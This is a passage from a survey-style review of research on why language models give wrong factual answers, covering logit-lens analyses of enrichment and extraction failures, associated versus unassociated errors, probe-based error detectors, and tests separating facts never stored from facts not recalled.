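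Yu and colleagues also examined 32 checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia 1.4B. Lower-layer MLPs learned to promote the right answer during roughly the first half of training, both for facts that the finished model recalled correctly and for its late-site errors. For early-site errors, they learned to suppress it. Upper-layer attention began to promote right answers only after the MLPs had mostly stopped improving, and only for facts that the finished model got right. So the model seems to learn enrichment before extraction, and for some facts it never learns extraction.

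The published version replaced the training analysis with an attempt to repair both steps. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on questions it had answered wrongly, using an extra objective for layers 20 to 25. The objective rewards MLP updates for promoting the right answer, and attention updates for promoting it over the old wrong answer. On reworded questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, accuracy was 47.6% for Llama-2 (41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning), 46.9% for Pythia (37.9%), and 43.8% for GPT-J (34.4%). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the gains over ordinary fine-tuning were 4 to 11 points. Llama-2 also kept 95.5% of its earlier correct answers on Natural Questions, compared with 82.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The method trains both steps for every error, regardless of type, so its success doesn't show that the sorting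 rule is accurate.

### How reliable is the sorting rule?

The rule can't detect errors, because using it requires the right answer. Anyone who has the right answer can find errors by comparing it with the model's answer. The rule is therefore a tool for studying known errors, and its value depends on how well it identifies their causes.

One weakness of Yu and colleagues' analysis is that it uses the logit lens in early layers, where the top-ranked words are hard to trust, as *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also concludes. The problem extends much further in BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, where *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found that the top word in more than half the layers was often just the last word the model had read. A poor readout can hide an attribute the model has loaded, or give a high rank to one it hasn't. Yu and colleagues acknowledge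 that the lens is only approximate and recommend trying the tuned lens.

Taking the best rank over all layers also gives the right answer many chances to pass the cut-off by luck. Suppose that the model knows nothing about a subject, and that the right answer's rank is random and independent in each layer. The chance of reaching the top 1% is then 1% per layer, and for the 32 layers of Llama-2 the chance of doing so at least once is

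$$1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 0.275$$

On these assumptions, more than a quarter of true enrichment failures would count as extraction failures. Correcting for this would lower the share of extraction failures from 77.9% to about 70% in Llama-2, and from 32.7% to about 11% in GPT-J, which has 28 layers.

These corrected figures are only illustrations. Ranks in neighbouring layers are probably similar, which gives the right answer fewer independent chances to reach the top 1%. But some answers may rank high for almost any subject of the right kind, as "English" might for people. Applying the rule to answers that belong to other subjects would give a better estimate. If "London" reached the top 1% for Anti Cimex as often as "Sweden" did, a high rank would be little evidence of what the model had loaded.

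The rule can also miss facts that the model stores outside the MLPs or in a form the lens can't decode. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) found an attention head in GPT-2 small whose learned matrices can map a country's name to its capital (*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*). The head produces some capitals even from the starting vector of the country's name, before any enrichment. Other heads carry the country's name to the prediction position, where a late MLP pushes the output towards the capital. A model could therefore correctly answer "Paris" without "Paris" ever ranking high at "France".

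*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that in transformers trained to memorise facts, each subject's starting vector already contained its attributes. A separate linear map for each relation could read them out almost perfectly, and the MLP worked mainly as a selector. If large language models store some facts this way, a low rank in the MLP readout doesn't show that the fact is missing. Geva and colleagues also found that the answers attention extracted ranked, on average, well outside the top 1% in the subject's readout. However, their readout used the whole running vector at one layer instead of the best MLP update.

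Some answers labelled as errors may be correct or reasonable. One of the paper's three examples of an extraction failure is a prompt about where Vladimir Nabokov was born. The model answered "Russia", which is correct, but the dataset gives the answer as "Germany". In an example of an enrichment failure, the model completed "Korrespodent is formed in" with "April" instead of "Ukraine". Yu and colleagues take such irrelevant answers as a sign that the model lacks general knowledge of the subject, but a date is a natural way to continue that sentence. Also, one version of the paper attributes the three enrichment examples to GPT-2 XL, and the other attributes them to Llama-2. These few examples can't show how common the problems are, but mislabelled answers and ambiguous prompts would affect the shares of both types of failure.

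### Errors about facts the model knows

A more direct way to show that the model has stored a fact is to get the model to state it. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked the chat version of Llama-2 7B about each fact in several wordings, up to four per relation, and kept the facts it got right in some wordings and wrong in others. They used these facts to compare what happens inside the model when it recalls a fact and when it fails to. Other researchers use similar behavioural tests to estimate how many errors involve stored facts.

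For example, the model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". When the prompt was "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", the continuation was that this was not clear from the biographical information provided. The study counts this as an error because the first ten tokens don't contain the answer. In a sample of about 200 errors, roughly half contained a wrong entity and the rest were uncertain or irrelevant, so the study's errors include more than wrong facts.

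Jiang and colleagues followed three tokens through the layers at the prediction position: the right answer when the model gave it, the right answer when the model failed to give it, and the wrong answer it gave instead. For each relation, they measured how often each token ranked first in the logit-lens readout at every layer except the final one, and took the highest rate. The table gives these rates averaged over the relations.

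| Token | Ranked first | Ranked in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, when the model gave it | 78% | 93% |
| Right answer, when the model failed to give it | 31% | 57% |
| Wrong answer that the model gave | 68% | 93% |

In most failures, the right answer never became the leading candidate, even though the model could produce it when the prompt was worded differently. It did reach the top five in more than half of the failed prompts. When the model answered correctly, the answer typically emerged around layer 20 of 32. According to the tuned lens, wrong answers were often present well before that, sometimes from the first layer. Jiang and colleagues think that in these cases the model makes an early guess and keeps it, without ever extracting the fact.

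They also found that when the model succeeded, attention and MLPs both supported the right answer, especially around layer 20. When it failed, the right answer still had some support around that layer, but MLPs near the end of the network then suppressed it and promoted the wrong one. In a further test on more than 200 pairs of prompts, the researchers zeroed individual updates. Zeroing those at the subject's tokens affected the right answer much less in failed prompts than in successful ones. They interpret this as a problem in how the model processes the question. Part of the difference may arise simply because the right answer already had a low probability in failed prompts and couldn't fall much further.

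Pairs of wordings can also test the rule Yu and colleagues used. Suppose a model answers "Isaac Barrow works in the field of" correctly but gets "Isaac Barrow's domain of work is" wrong. Both prompts begin with his name, and attention can't bring in information from later words, so the model computes the same vectors at "Isaac" and "Barrow" in both. Unless the correct answer was a lucky guess, those vectors contained enough information to produce it, so the failure on the second prompt must have happened later.

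The rule uses only the MLP updates at the subject, so it would give the right answer the same rank in both prompts. If that rank were outside the top 1%, the rule would mislabel the wrong answer as an enrichment failure. ParaRel has several wordings for each relation, so researchers could count how often this happens. The count would give a minimum error rate for the rule without relying on the logit lens.

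### When the right answer emerges and then disappears

The late MLPs in these experiments suggest a third type of failure, in which the model loads the attribute and moves it to the prediction position but still doesn't give it as the answer. In some of Jiang and colleagues' failed prompts, the right answer was about as likely around layer 20 as in successful ones, but later layers then suppressed it. Yu and colleagues' rule would normally count such a case as an extraction failure, even though extraction had worked.

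Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, measured how often a model recalls the right answer in English but fails to give it in the language of the prompt. Llama-3.2-3B often recalls a fact in English first and converts the answer to the prompt's language in its last layers. With Japanese prompts, it gave the right answer only 21.3% of the time. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer reached the top of the readout at around layer 21, but the Japanese answer never did. In the other 78.3%, the model didn't find the English answer either.

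Lu and colleagues also repaired many of these late failures. They computed the average difference between the model's internal vectors when it translates a word and when it recalls a fact, and added this difference at layer 21. Across all the languages they tested, the model then successfully converted 68% of its correct English answers, up from 40%. The fact was already available at that layer, and this change was enough for the model to output it. This is stronger evidence for a separate late failure than a readout alone, though the experiment involves a translation step that English prompts don't need.

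The same experiments suggest that recall can also fail before extraction because information about the relation doesn't reach the prediction position. At layer 16, the word for the relation, such as "religion", ranked first at that position for 43% of English prompts but only 33% of prompts in other languages. Without this information, later heads may not read the right attribute from the subject, however well the model has enriched it. Under Yu and colleagues' rule, this would again count as an extraction failure.

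Suppression in the last layers is not by itself a sign of error. Lv and colleagues found that the final layer lowers the probability of correct answers in all the models they tested, from GPT-2 small to Llama-2 7B, by pushing the output towards common words. They think this protects the model from large penalties during training when it is confidently wrong. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that late layers also override correct information when models count the letters in a word, a task with no stored fact to recall. To recognise a late failure, a detector would have to find either more suppression than usual or a different answer overtaking the leading one.

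Chughtai and colleagues found that models recall a fact by adding up several contributions, so errors with mixed causes are also likely. A model might load the attribute weakly, select it weakly and then suppress it slightly, with no single step responsible for the error. Sorting such errors by their largest cause can still be useful, but fixing that cause alone may not correct them.

### Predicting errors from the layer curves

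Unlike the sorting rule, the layer curves can help detect errors without knowing the right answer. Jiang and colleagues recorded the probability of the model's own first output token at every layer and trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to separate right answers from wrong ones. They used 80% of the curves for training and the rest for testing. The table gives the share of answers the classifier labeled correctly.

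| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B chat | 83.9% | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| Llama-2 13B chat | 84.9% | 84.0% | 87.8% |
| OPT 6.7B | 85.6% | 85.8% | 86.5% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 82.4% | 76.4% | 82.2% |

The paper doesn't give the proportions of right and wrong answers in the test data, so it is hard to tell how much better than guessing these figures are. It also doesn't compare the classifier with the model's confidence, even though the last point on each curve is close to that confidence and may account for much of the classifier's accuracy. The random split could also put the same facts and wordings in both training and test data. The classifier could then do well by learning that answers after "It is" are often vague, without detecting a failure of recall.

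Evidence from other tasks suggests that the shape of the curve adds little. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) used the tuned lens to compare right and wrong answers in five models on 11 multiple-choice datasets. The probability of the chosen answer jumped at about the same layer in both cases. After the jump, the probability was lower for wrong answers, but a detector based on confidence would already use most of that difference. Models tended to settle on wrong answers slightly later. The correlation between being wrong and settling late was positive in 97% of the comparisons, but below 0.3 in 80% of them.

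These results make it unlikely that one typical curve marks wrong answers in general, so anyone using the classifier would need to test it on new relations and wordings. They don't refute the results of Jiang and colleagues, because in a multiple-choice test the model outputs a letter, and many of the questions require reading or reasoning. Kim and colleagues also didn't separate errors about known facts from other errors.

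### Finding the failed stage without the right answer

A detector based on the layer curves may indicate that an answer is wrong, but not which step failed. If the right answer is unknown, one option for finding the step is to list plausible candidates, such as all countries for a question whose answer is a country, and measure how strongly the subject's vector supports each. If no candidate stands out, the model probably failed to load the fact. If one stands out but the model gives another, extraction probably failed. If a candidate leads at the prediction position in the middle layers and then loses its lead, the failure came later.

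This method would still miss errors in which the subject's vector most strongly supports the wrong answer. The model would load, extract and output that answer just as it does a correct one, which is why associated errors are so difficult to detect. Without knowing the right answer, a detector could also measure how easily noise in the subject's name changes the model's answer. But Meng and colleagues found that noise also lowers the probability of correct answers considerably, so an answer that changes easily could be a correct one or an extraction failure.

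The detector would also need a better way to read the subject's vector. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) proposes an "entity lens", which estimates how changes in a subject's vector affect the model's output about that subject. The researchers calibrate the lens on other subjects of the same type, using one neutral prompt, so it needs neither the relation nor the right answer. They aim to predict which relations a simple linear map can decode. Using the lens to find errors would require showing that the model can't retrieve the attributes the lens ranks low.

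To train and test such a detector, researchers would need errors for which independent evidence shows which step failed. A detector trained on labels from the logit-lens rule would learn to reproduce that rule's mistakes. Researchers could find errors that arise after enrichment by comparing pairs of wordings that begin with the same name, and could use patching to test whether restoring a particular step corrects the answer. Real enrichment failures would be harder to find, because a model that fails in every wording may still have loaded the fact.

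Measuring the components that cause an answer may not improve detection much. Yu and colleagues included an error detector in the first version of their paper but left it out of the published one. The detector used estimates of how much each part of GPT-2 XL contributed to the model's answer, without needing the right answer. It classified 70.7% of ParaRel answers correctly, compared with 69.9% for the best alternative they tried, which used gradients. The scores were 69.8% and 68.3% on Natural Questions, and 60.8% and 60.1% on TruthfulQA. Guessing would score 50%, and they didn't compare the detector with using the model's confidence.

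Finding the failed step is difficult even when the information is in plain text. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) studied systems that retrieve documents before answering. These systems can make an error because the needed fact is missing or because the model fails to use it. A method given annotations of which paragraphs contained the answer could tell whether the fact was present with 83.4% accuracy. The best method without these annotations reached 68.1%, and its signal was almost useless on questions the system got wrong (a correlation of 0.04). Evaluations of a stage detector for recall should therefore report accuracy on wrong answers separately, since a good average could come mostly from questions the model answered correctly.

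## Which errors pass through recall as correct answers do?

A model can give a wrong answer even when every step of recall works. Suppose it has learned a strong link between Barack Obama and Chicago, where he taught law. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", it may add "Chicago" to its representation of his name, move it to the prediction position and output it, just as it would if asked where he taught. By contrast, a model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" has no stored facts about her to recall, so it invents a city that fits the sentence.

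Cheang and colleagues use these examples to distinguish associated errors, which depend strongly on what the model has learned about the subject ("Chicago"), from unassociated errors, which depend little on it ("Portland"). They argue that a model's internal values mainly show whether it is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true.

The first version of *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) concluded that models encode only patterns of recall, not truthfulness. The July 2026 version turns the title into a question and says that internal states "mainly" reflect recall. The main detector scores are the same in both versions. The milder wording fits those scores better, because the best detector does clearly better than chance even on associated errors.

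### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject

Cheang and colleagues collected facts from Wikidata about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. The Obama example illustrates the argument but isn't from the experiment, which didn't cover birthplaces. They left out relations whose answers can be more or less detailed, such as locations, and relations a model can often guess from a name, such as citizenship. They asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 the same 12,293 questions and compared each answer with Wikidata's, using another language model to judge answers that didn't match directly.

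To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the subject tokens and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved. If $P$ is the original distribution and $Q$ is the one after blocking, the Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each with their average, $M$:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. Cheang and colleagues call an error associated if its divergence is larger than the average for the model's correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

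Suppose blocking attention to "Barack Obama" cuts the probability of "Chicago" from 80% to 20%. If we treat all other words as a single outcome, the divergence is about 0.28. If blocking attention to "Brenda Johnston" cuts the probability of "Portland" only from 30% to 25%, the divergence is about 0.002. If the divergence for correct answers averages 0.15, the first error would be associated and the second unassociated.

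| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |
| Associated errors, share of all errors | 16% | 14% |

The 16% is the share of errors that depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does. Many correct answers must themselves fall below that average, so an error can depend on the subject as much as they do and still count as unassociated. The 16% is therefore not an estimate of how many errors involve any knowledge of the subject.

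### Following both types through the model

Cheang and colleagues next repeated the interventions that earlier researchers used on correct answers. They corrupted the subject's vectors at each layer, blocked attention from the prediction position to the subject five layers at a time, and corrupted the vectors at the prediction position. The results for correct answers matched Geva and colleagues' account of recall, and associated errors followed the same pattern. The interventions had much smaller effects on unassociated errors.

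They also compared the internal values of undisturbed runs. The table gives their results for LLaMA-3-8B, and the patterns in Mistral were similar.

| Measure | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the subject's vectors, relative to correct answers | 1 | about 0.99 | about 0.95 in layers 10–15 |
| Attention contribution from the subject, middle layers | Large | Large | Smaller |
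| Similarity between prompts at the prediction position, layer 25 | about 0.2 | about 0.2 | about 0.5 |
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | Low | Low | High |

The similarity in the third row is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of different prompts in the same group. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. It starts at about 0.9 for all three groups because the prompts share most of their wording. The vectors move apart when the model moves facts about a particular person to the prediction position, but if it moves little, they stay close together and the model spreads its probability over many possible names.

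The difference in length at the subject is only about 5%, but for unassociated errors, the subject's input to the early MLPs is also less aligned with the directions those MLPs respond to most strongly. Cheang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned too little about these subjects during training.

They also measured how well the groups separate at the prediction position, using a silhouette score, which is near 1 for distinct clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. In LLaMA, the score was 0.40 for unassociated errors and correct answers, but 0.002 for associated errors and correct answers. A useful detector may still be possible, because two groups can overlap almost everywhere and still differ slightly along one direction, which a linear probe can use.

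### What each detector catches

For each type of error, Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, then tested them on 200 of each. They averaged the results over five random splits. The table gives AUROCs for these probes and for simpler scores that need no probe.

| Detector | LLaMA: associated | LLaMA: unassociated | Mistral: associated | Mistral: unassociated |
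|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's vectors | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Vector at the prediction position | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Agreement between five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

An appendix gives different Mistral figures for the subject's vectors (0.59 and 0.89) and popularity (0.57 and 0.81), but the pattern is the same.

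Every method detects unassociated errors well and associated errors poorly. Confidence, often a strong baseline, does not help detect associated errors. In Mistral it does slightly worse than guessing, because the model tends to be a little more confident in these errors than in its correct answers. Asking the same question several times helps only a little, because a strong association tends to produce the same wrong answer each time.

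The best detector reads the vector at the prediction position in the last layer. For LLaMA, its score on associated errors has a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72, well above chance. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches 60% of associated errors but also flags 32% of correct answers, so a system that looked up every flagged answer would do many unnecessary lookups. The version trained on unassociated errors catches 87% of those errors and flags fewer than 8% of correct answers.

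### How the mix of errors changes a detector's score

A single AUROC for all errors hides this difference, and it can change when the mix of errors changes, even if the detector stays the same. If a share $q$ of the errors are associated, the random error that AUROC compares with a correct answer is associated with probability $q$, so for a fixed detector

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-q)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{unassociated}} + q\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{associated}}$$

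With the attention probe's scores for LLaMA, the AUROC becomes 0.92 − 0.34$q$. This is about 0.87 if 16% of errors are associated, as in the whole dataset, and 0.75 if half are.

The mix depends heavily on how well known the subjects are. Cheang and colleagues split the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. The last column of the table gives the formula's results for the lowest and highest groups.

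| LLaMA-3-8B | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | Associated share of errors | AUROC from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-known subjects | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% | 0.92 |
| Best-known subjects | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% | 0.82 |

These AUROCs are illustrative because the formula needs one fixed detector, and Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each type of error. The formula also assumes that correct answers get similar scores in every group. When Cheang and colleagues trained probes on both types together, performance on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8, so a detector trained on mixed errors could do worse than the formula's estimate.

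A detector will score better on a test set full of obscure names than on questions about famous people. Cheang and colleagues point out that if people mostly ask about well-known subjects, associated errors could be a substantial part of what they encounter. But even for the best-known subjects in this test, unassociated errors are more than twice as common as associated ones.

The mix of errors may also change as models improve. If a better version of LLaMA-3-8B corrected half of its unassociated errors and none of its associated ones, the associated share would rise from 16% to 28%. The formula's AUROC would fall from 0.87 to 0.83, although the model would make far fewer mistakes. Such a shift might partly explain why confidence and attention detected errors about films and songs less well in Llama-2 70B than in the 7B model, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues didn't separate associated errors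 from unassociated ones.

### Training a model to refuse

If a model's internal values distinguish its errors from its correct answers, training should be able to teach it to refuse the questions it would get wrong. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,000 questions it had answered wrongly, replacing the answers with refusals, and on 1,000 questions it had answered correctly, keeping those answers. They trained one version of each model with unassociated errors and another with associated errors, then tested both on new questions.

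The LLaMA version trained on unassociated errors refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It also refused 28% of the questions that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those the original model had answered correctly. So it refused associated errors no more often than correct answers, as one would expect if the internal values of the two overlap. Losing almost three in ten correct answers is also a serious drawback of the training.

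The version trained on associated errors refused only 33% of new questions of that kind and 23.5% of questions with unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to how varied the internal values are. Unassociated errors share a pattern that training can link to refusal. Associated errors reflect facts about particular people, so learning to refuse one question does little to help the model refuse the next. The 82% and 33% come from two separately trained models, so they show how well each kind of refusal generalises, not how one model treats both kinds.

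### How much of the similarity comes from the labels?

Some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers comes from how the errors were labelled. Cheang and colleagues selected the errors whose output changed most when they blocked attention to the subject, so we would expect attention to move a lot of information from the subject in those cases. They acknowledge this and cite the other two interventions as independent evidence. Corrupting the prediction position is a better check than corrupting the subject's vectors, which is only partly independent because those vectors affect the output mainly through the attention that the labelling blocked.

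The labels probably favour confident errors too. If a model puts 80% of its probability on one name because of the subject, blocking the subject can move most of that probability elsewhere. If the model spreads its probability over many common names, there is less to move. Choosing errors with a large shift would then tend to select those with low entropy, which would partly explain why they can't be distinguished from correct answers by the probability of the answer.

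The labels don't use page views, so the link with popularity is harder to attribute to them. The labelling also didn't guarantee that over a thousand errors per model would exceed the threshold. Some wrong answers clearly depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does. But the threshold divides a continuous range, and moving it would change both the 16% and the detector scores. Plotting detector performance against the size of the shift would show whether errors become steadily harder to detect or fall into two distinct groups.

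The low scores also don't set a limit for every detector. Cheang and colleagues tested linear probes on two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short prompts about four relations. Their probes read the prompt before the model wrote an answer. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* probed the answer's tokens instead, in 12 models. These probes relied more often on information flowing from the question to the answer when the subject was popular, and on the answer alone when it was obscure. Using different probes for the two cases improved detection by up to 10%. The study doesn't report results for associated errors separately, so it is unclear whether the improvement extends to them.

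### Are associated errors extraction failures?

Associated errors resemble the extraction failures that Yu and colleagues described. In both, a strong association between the subject and the wrong answer seems to cause the error. But an extraction failure requires the right attribute to be present at the subject, while an associated error requires the model's actual answer to depend on the subject. An error can meet either condition without the other.

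| | Answer depends strongly on the subject | Answer depends little on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Right attribute loaded | "Chicago" for Obama, with "Honolulu" also loaded | A common city name for Obama, although the model had loaded "Honolulu" |
| Right attribute not loaded | "Chicago" for Obama, with "Honolulu" missing | "Portland" for Brenda Johnston |

The two cases of "Chicago" need different repairs, but both would count as associated errors, so you can't tell from that label which repair to try.

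The published percentages give no reason to think that extraction failures and associated errors are the same category. Yu and colleagues classified 78% of Llama-2 7B's errors as extraction failures, while 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's errors were associated. The models, questions and thresholds all differed, so these figures can't be used to estimate how much the categories overlap. Applying both classification rules to the same set of errors would measure the overlap.

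### Evidence from other models

If internal signals mostly reflect recognition of the subject, they should separate famous names from invented ones much better than they separate right from wrong answers about famous people. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested this on four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Linear probes separated famous subjects from invented ones with AUROCs of at least 0.99 in every model. Yet by a strict standard, the largest model was consistently correct about only 19 of 42 famous athletes, and the smallest about none. Some errors added false achievements to a true description, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

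Attempts to tell right answers about these athletes from wrong ones gave inconsistent results. A probe reached 0.93 on the largest model, but one probe in another test did worse than a control with shuffled labels. Comparing five sampled answers gave an AUROC of up to 0.87, better than the measures of how widely activity spread through the network. With only 42 athletes, none of these figures is precise.

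A follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), cites Cheang and colleagues' work as pointing to the same conclusion. But familiarity still helped somewhat to predict errors. In two of the twelve models, Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B, it added information beyond the subject's page views and type. On average, detectors that examined the finished answer predicted errors better than those that examined only the question.

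The follow-up also found that familiarity can control refusal directly. Brzezinka shifted the activations of Gemma-4-12B at one layer along a "familiarity" direction. Shifting them one way raised refusals about well-known subjects from 24% to 100%, and shifting them the other way lowered refusals about unknown subjects from 73% to zero. If a model refuses because a name is unfamiliar, that mechanism won't prevent it from making an associated error about a famous person.

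Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, deliberately created misleading associations. They generated 20,000 fictional people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and linked surnames to particular attributes. Each person had the attribute linked to their surname with probability $\rho$, and a random one otherwise. They trained small GPT-2-style models on biographies of some of these people, and further trained the existing SmolLM2-1.7B in a similar way. As $\rho$ increased, measures of the model's uncertainty, an attention score and linear probes all became much worse at detecting errors.

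Wang and colleagues varied only the strength of the association, so their result is stronger evidence of a cause than a comparison of natural errors. It also shows that an error can depend on the subject's name even when the model knows nothing about the person. For example, a model that wrongly guesses a Russian birthplace from a surname ending in "-kov" is using the subject tokens, so Cheang and colleagues' rule could label the error "associated". Cheang and colleagues' data probably contains few such cases, because they avoided relations that are easy to guess from a name.

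Training models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective as $\rho$ increased, and models with up to 1 billion parameters did no better than smaller ones. Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason using kernel regression, a much simpler kind of model. They prove that kernel regression models that generalise well must rely on such correlations and so become confident about cases they have never seen. Unfamiliar cases are easy to detect with a model that only memorises its training data, but that model can't generalise.

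They then tested larger models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They grouped the questions by how often the names in the question and the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, all the detectors got worse as this overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the highest group. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, they could only ask the models for their confidence and compare repeated answers. Both confidence and consistency rose with the overlap. Names also appear together when the facts linking them are true, so the overlap is only a rough measure of misleading association.

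### Removing the words that mislead the model

A detector might do better by changing the question and seeing how the model's preference shifts. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this with two-choice questions in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. In one, the model has to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the act All-Stars. The second clue rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him, possibly because it links him more strongly with the record label.

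Tong and colleagues remove each clue in turn and measure how much the model's preference between the two names changes. They then delete an influential clue and repeat the test on the rest. If "Warner Bros. Records" caused the error, deleting it should lead the model to choose Stewart, and the All-Stars clue should now have a strong effect. If the model had already chosen Stewart because of the All-Stars clue, deleting that clue should leave it without a clear preference, because the record label fits both musicians. A classifier learns to distinguish these patterns.

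The strength of a clue's effect isn't enough to identify an error. Removing a clue about a scientist's awards, education or work changed the model's preference by about 0.45 on average when the answer was wrong and 0.50 when it was right. Similarly, Cheang and colleagues found that correct answers and errors can depend equally strongly on an association with the subject. In a separate experiment, Tong and colleagues further trained three models on facts about fictional people. The more often a fact about a person appeared in this training, the more it later shifted the model's answers towards that person.

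The two-step test worked best when separate checks had shown that the model had learned the necessary facts. In that case, the test's AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on questions about scientists was 0.91, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 for three methods based on internal values and 0.52 to 0.59 for three based on uncertainty. On all the scientist questions, including those about facts the model might not have learned, the test scored 0.79. A detector trained only on questions about scientists scored 0.93 on new questions about athletes, musicians and buildings.

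Models often get this kind of question wrong even when they know the relevant facts. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), one configuration of Anthropic's Claude answered both underlying questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it then chose the wrong scientist.

The test is harder to apply to the short prompts that Cheang and colleagues used. It requires a rival answer to compare with the model's own, many extra runs, and a question with several clues. "Barack Obama was born in the city of" contains only a subject and a relation. Deleting his name would remove the association with Chicago, but also the information the model needs to answer "Honolulu".

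## How many errors are facts never stored, and how many are facts not reached?

A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" may still have stored "Honolulu". Researchers can look for a stored fact by asking for it in several ways and checking whether the model ever answers correctly. This doesn't require reading the model's internal values, so they can also test closed models such as GPT-5, whose internal values outsiders can't record.

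In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. They count an error as an encoding failure if the model shows no sign of having stored the fact, and as a recall failure if it has stored the fact but doesn't produce it when asked. In the strongest models they tested, most errors were recall failures.

### Testing what a model has stored

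Calderon and colleagues took their facts from Wikipedia because developers probably trained their models on it. One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. To test whether a model has stored this fact, the researchers give it the opening of the Wikipedia article, up to "along with bassist", and check whether it continues with Paterson's name. A second version of the test replaces the unfinished sentence with a question, because chat models don't always continue a passage in the expected way.

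The recall test has four short questions, given without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, and two are reversed to ask for the band. In each pair, one question is worded much like Wikipedia and the other is more casual.

Each model answers every question eight times, and another language model grades the answers. A question's grade is the share of correct answers, leaving out any that are only partly right or can't be judged:

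$$g(q) = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}}$$

A fact $f$ has two encoding tests, $E_f$, and four recall questions, $Q_f$. The two definitions are then

$$\text{encoded: } \max_{q \in E_f} g(q) > 0.5, \qquad \text{known: } \min_{q \in Q_f} g(q) > 0.5$$

Suppose a model completes the passage correctly in seven of eight attempts, names the bassist in six of eight for each wording, and names the band in five of eight for one wording but three of eight for the other. The model has encoded the fact but doesn't count as knowing it, because one of the four grades, the three of eight, is below 0.5.

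The researchers test recall with and without thinking, where thinking means that the model writes intermediate text before it answers. They test encoding only without thinking, since a model might otherwise work out a fact it had never stored. An encoded fact that the model recalls only with thinking counts as "recall with thinking", and one that it can't recall even with thinking counts as a recall failure. In rare cases, a model fails both encoding tests but answers correctly with thinking, perhaps by inferring the answer from other facts.

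### What the models had stored and could recall

The table gives the main results for seven of the models, as shares of all facts. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, gives recall failures as a share of all encoding and recall failures.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall only with thinking | Direct recall | Recall failures, share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
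| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 32.8% | 7.4% | 23.6% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 13% |

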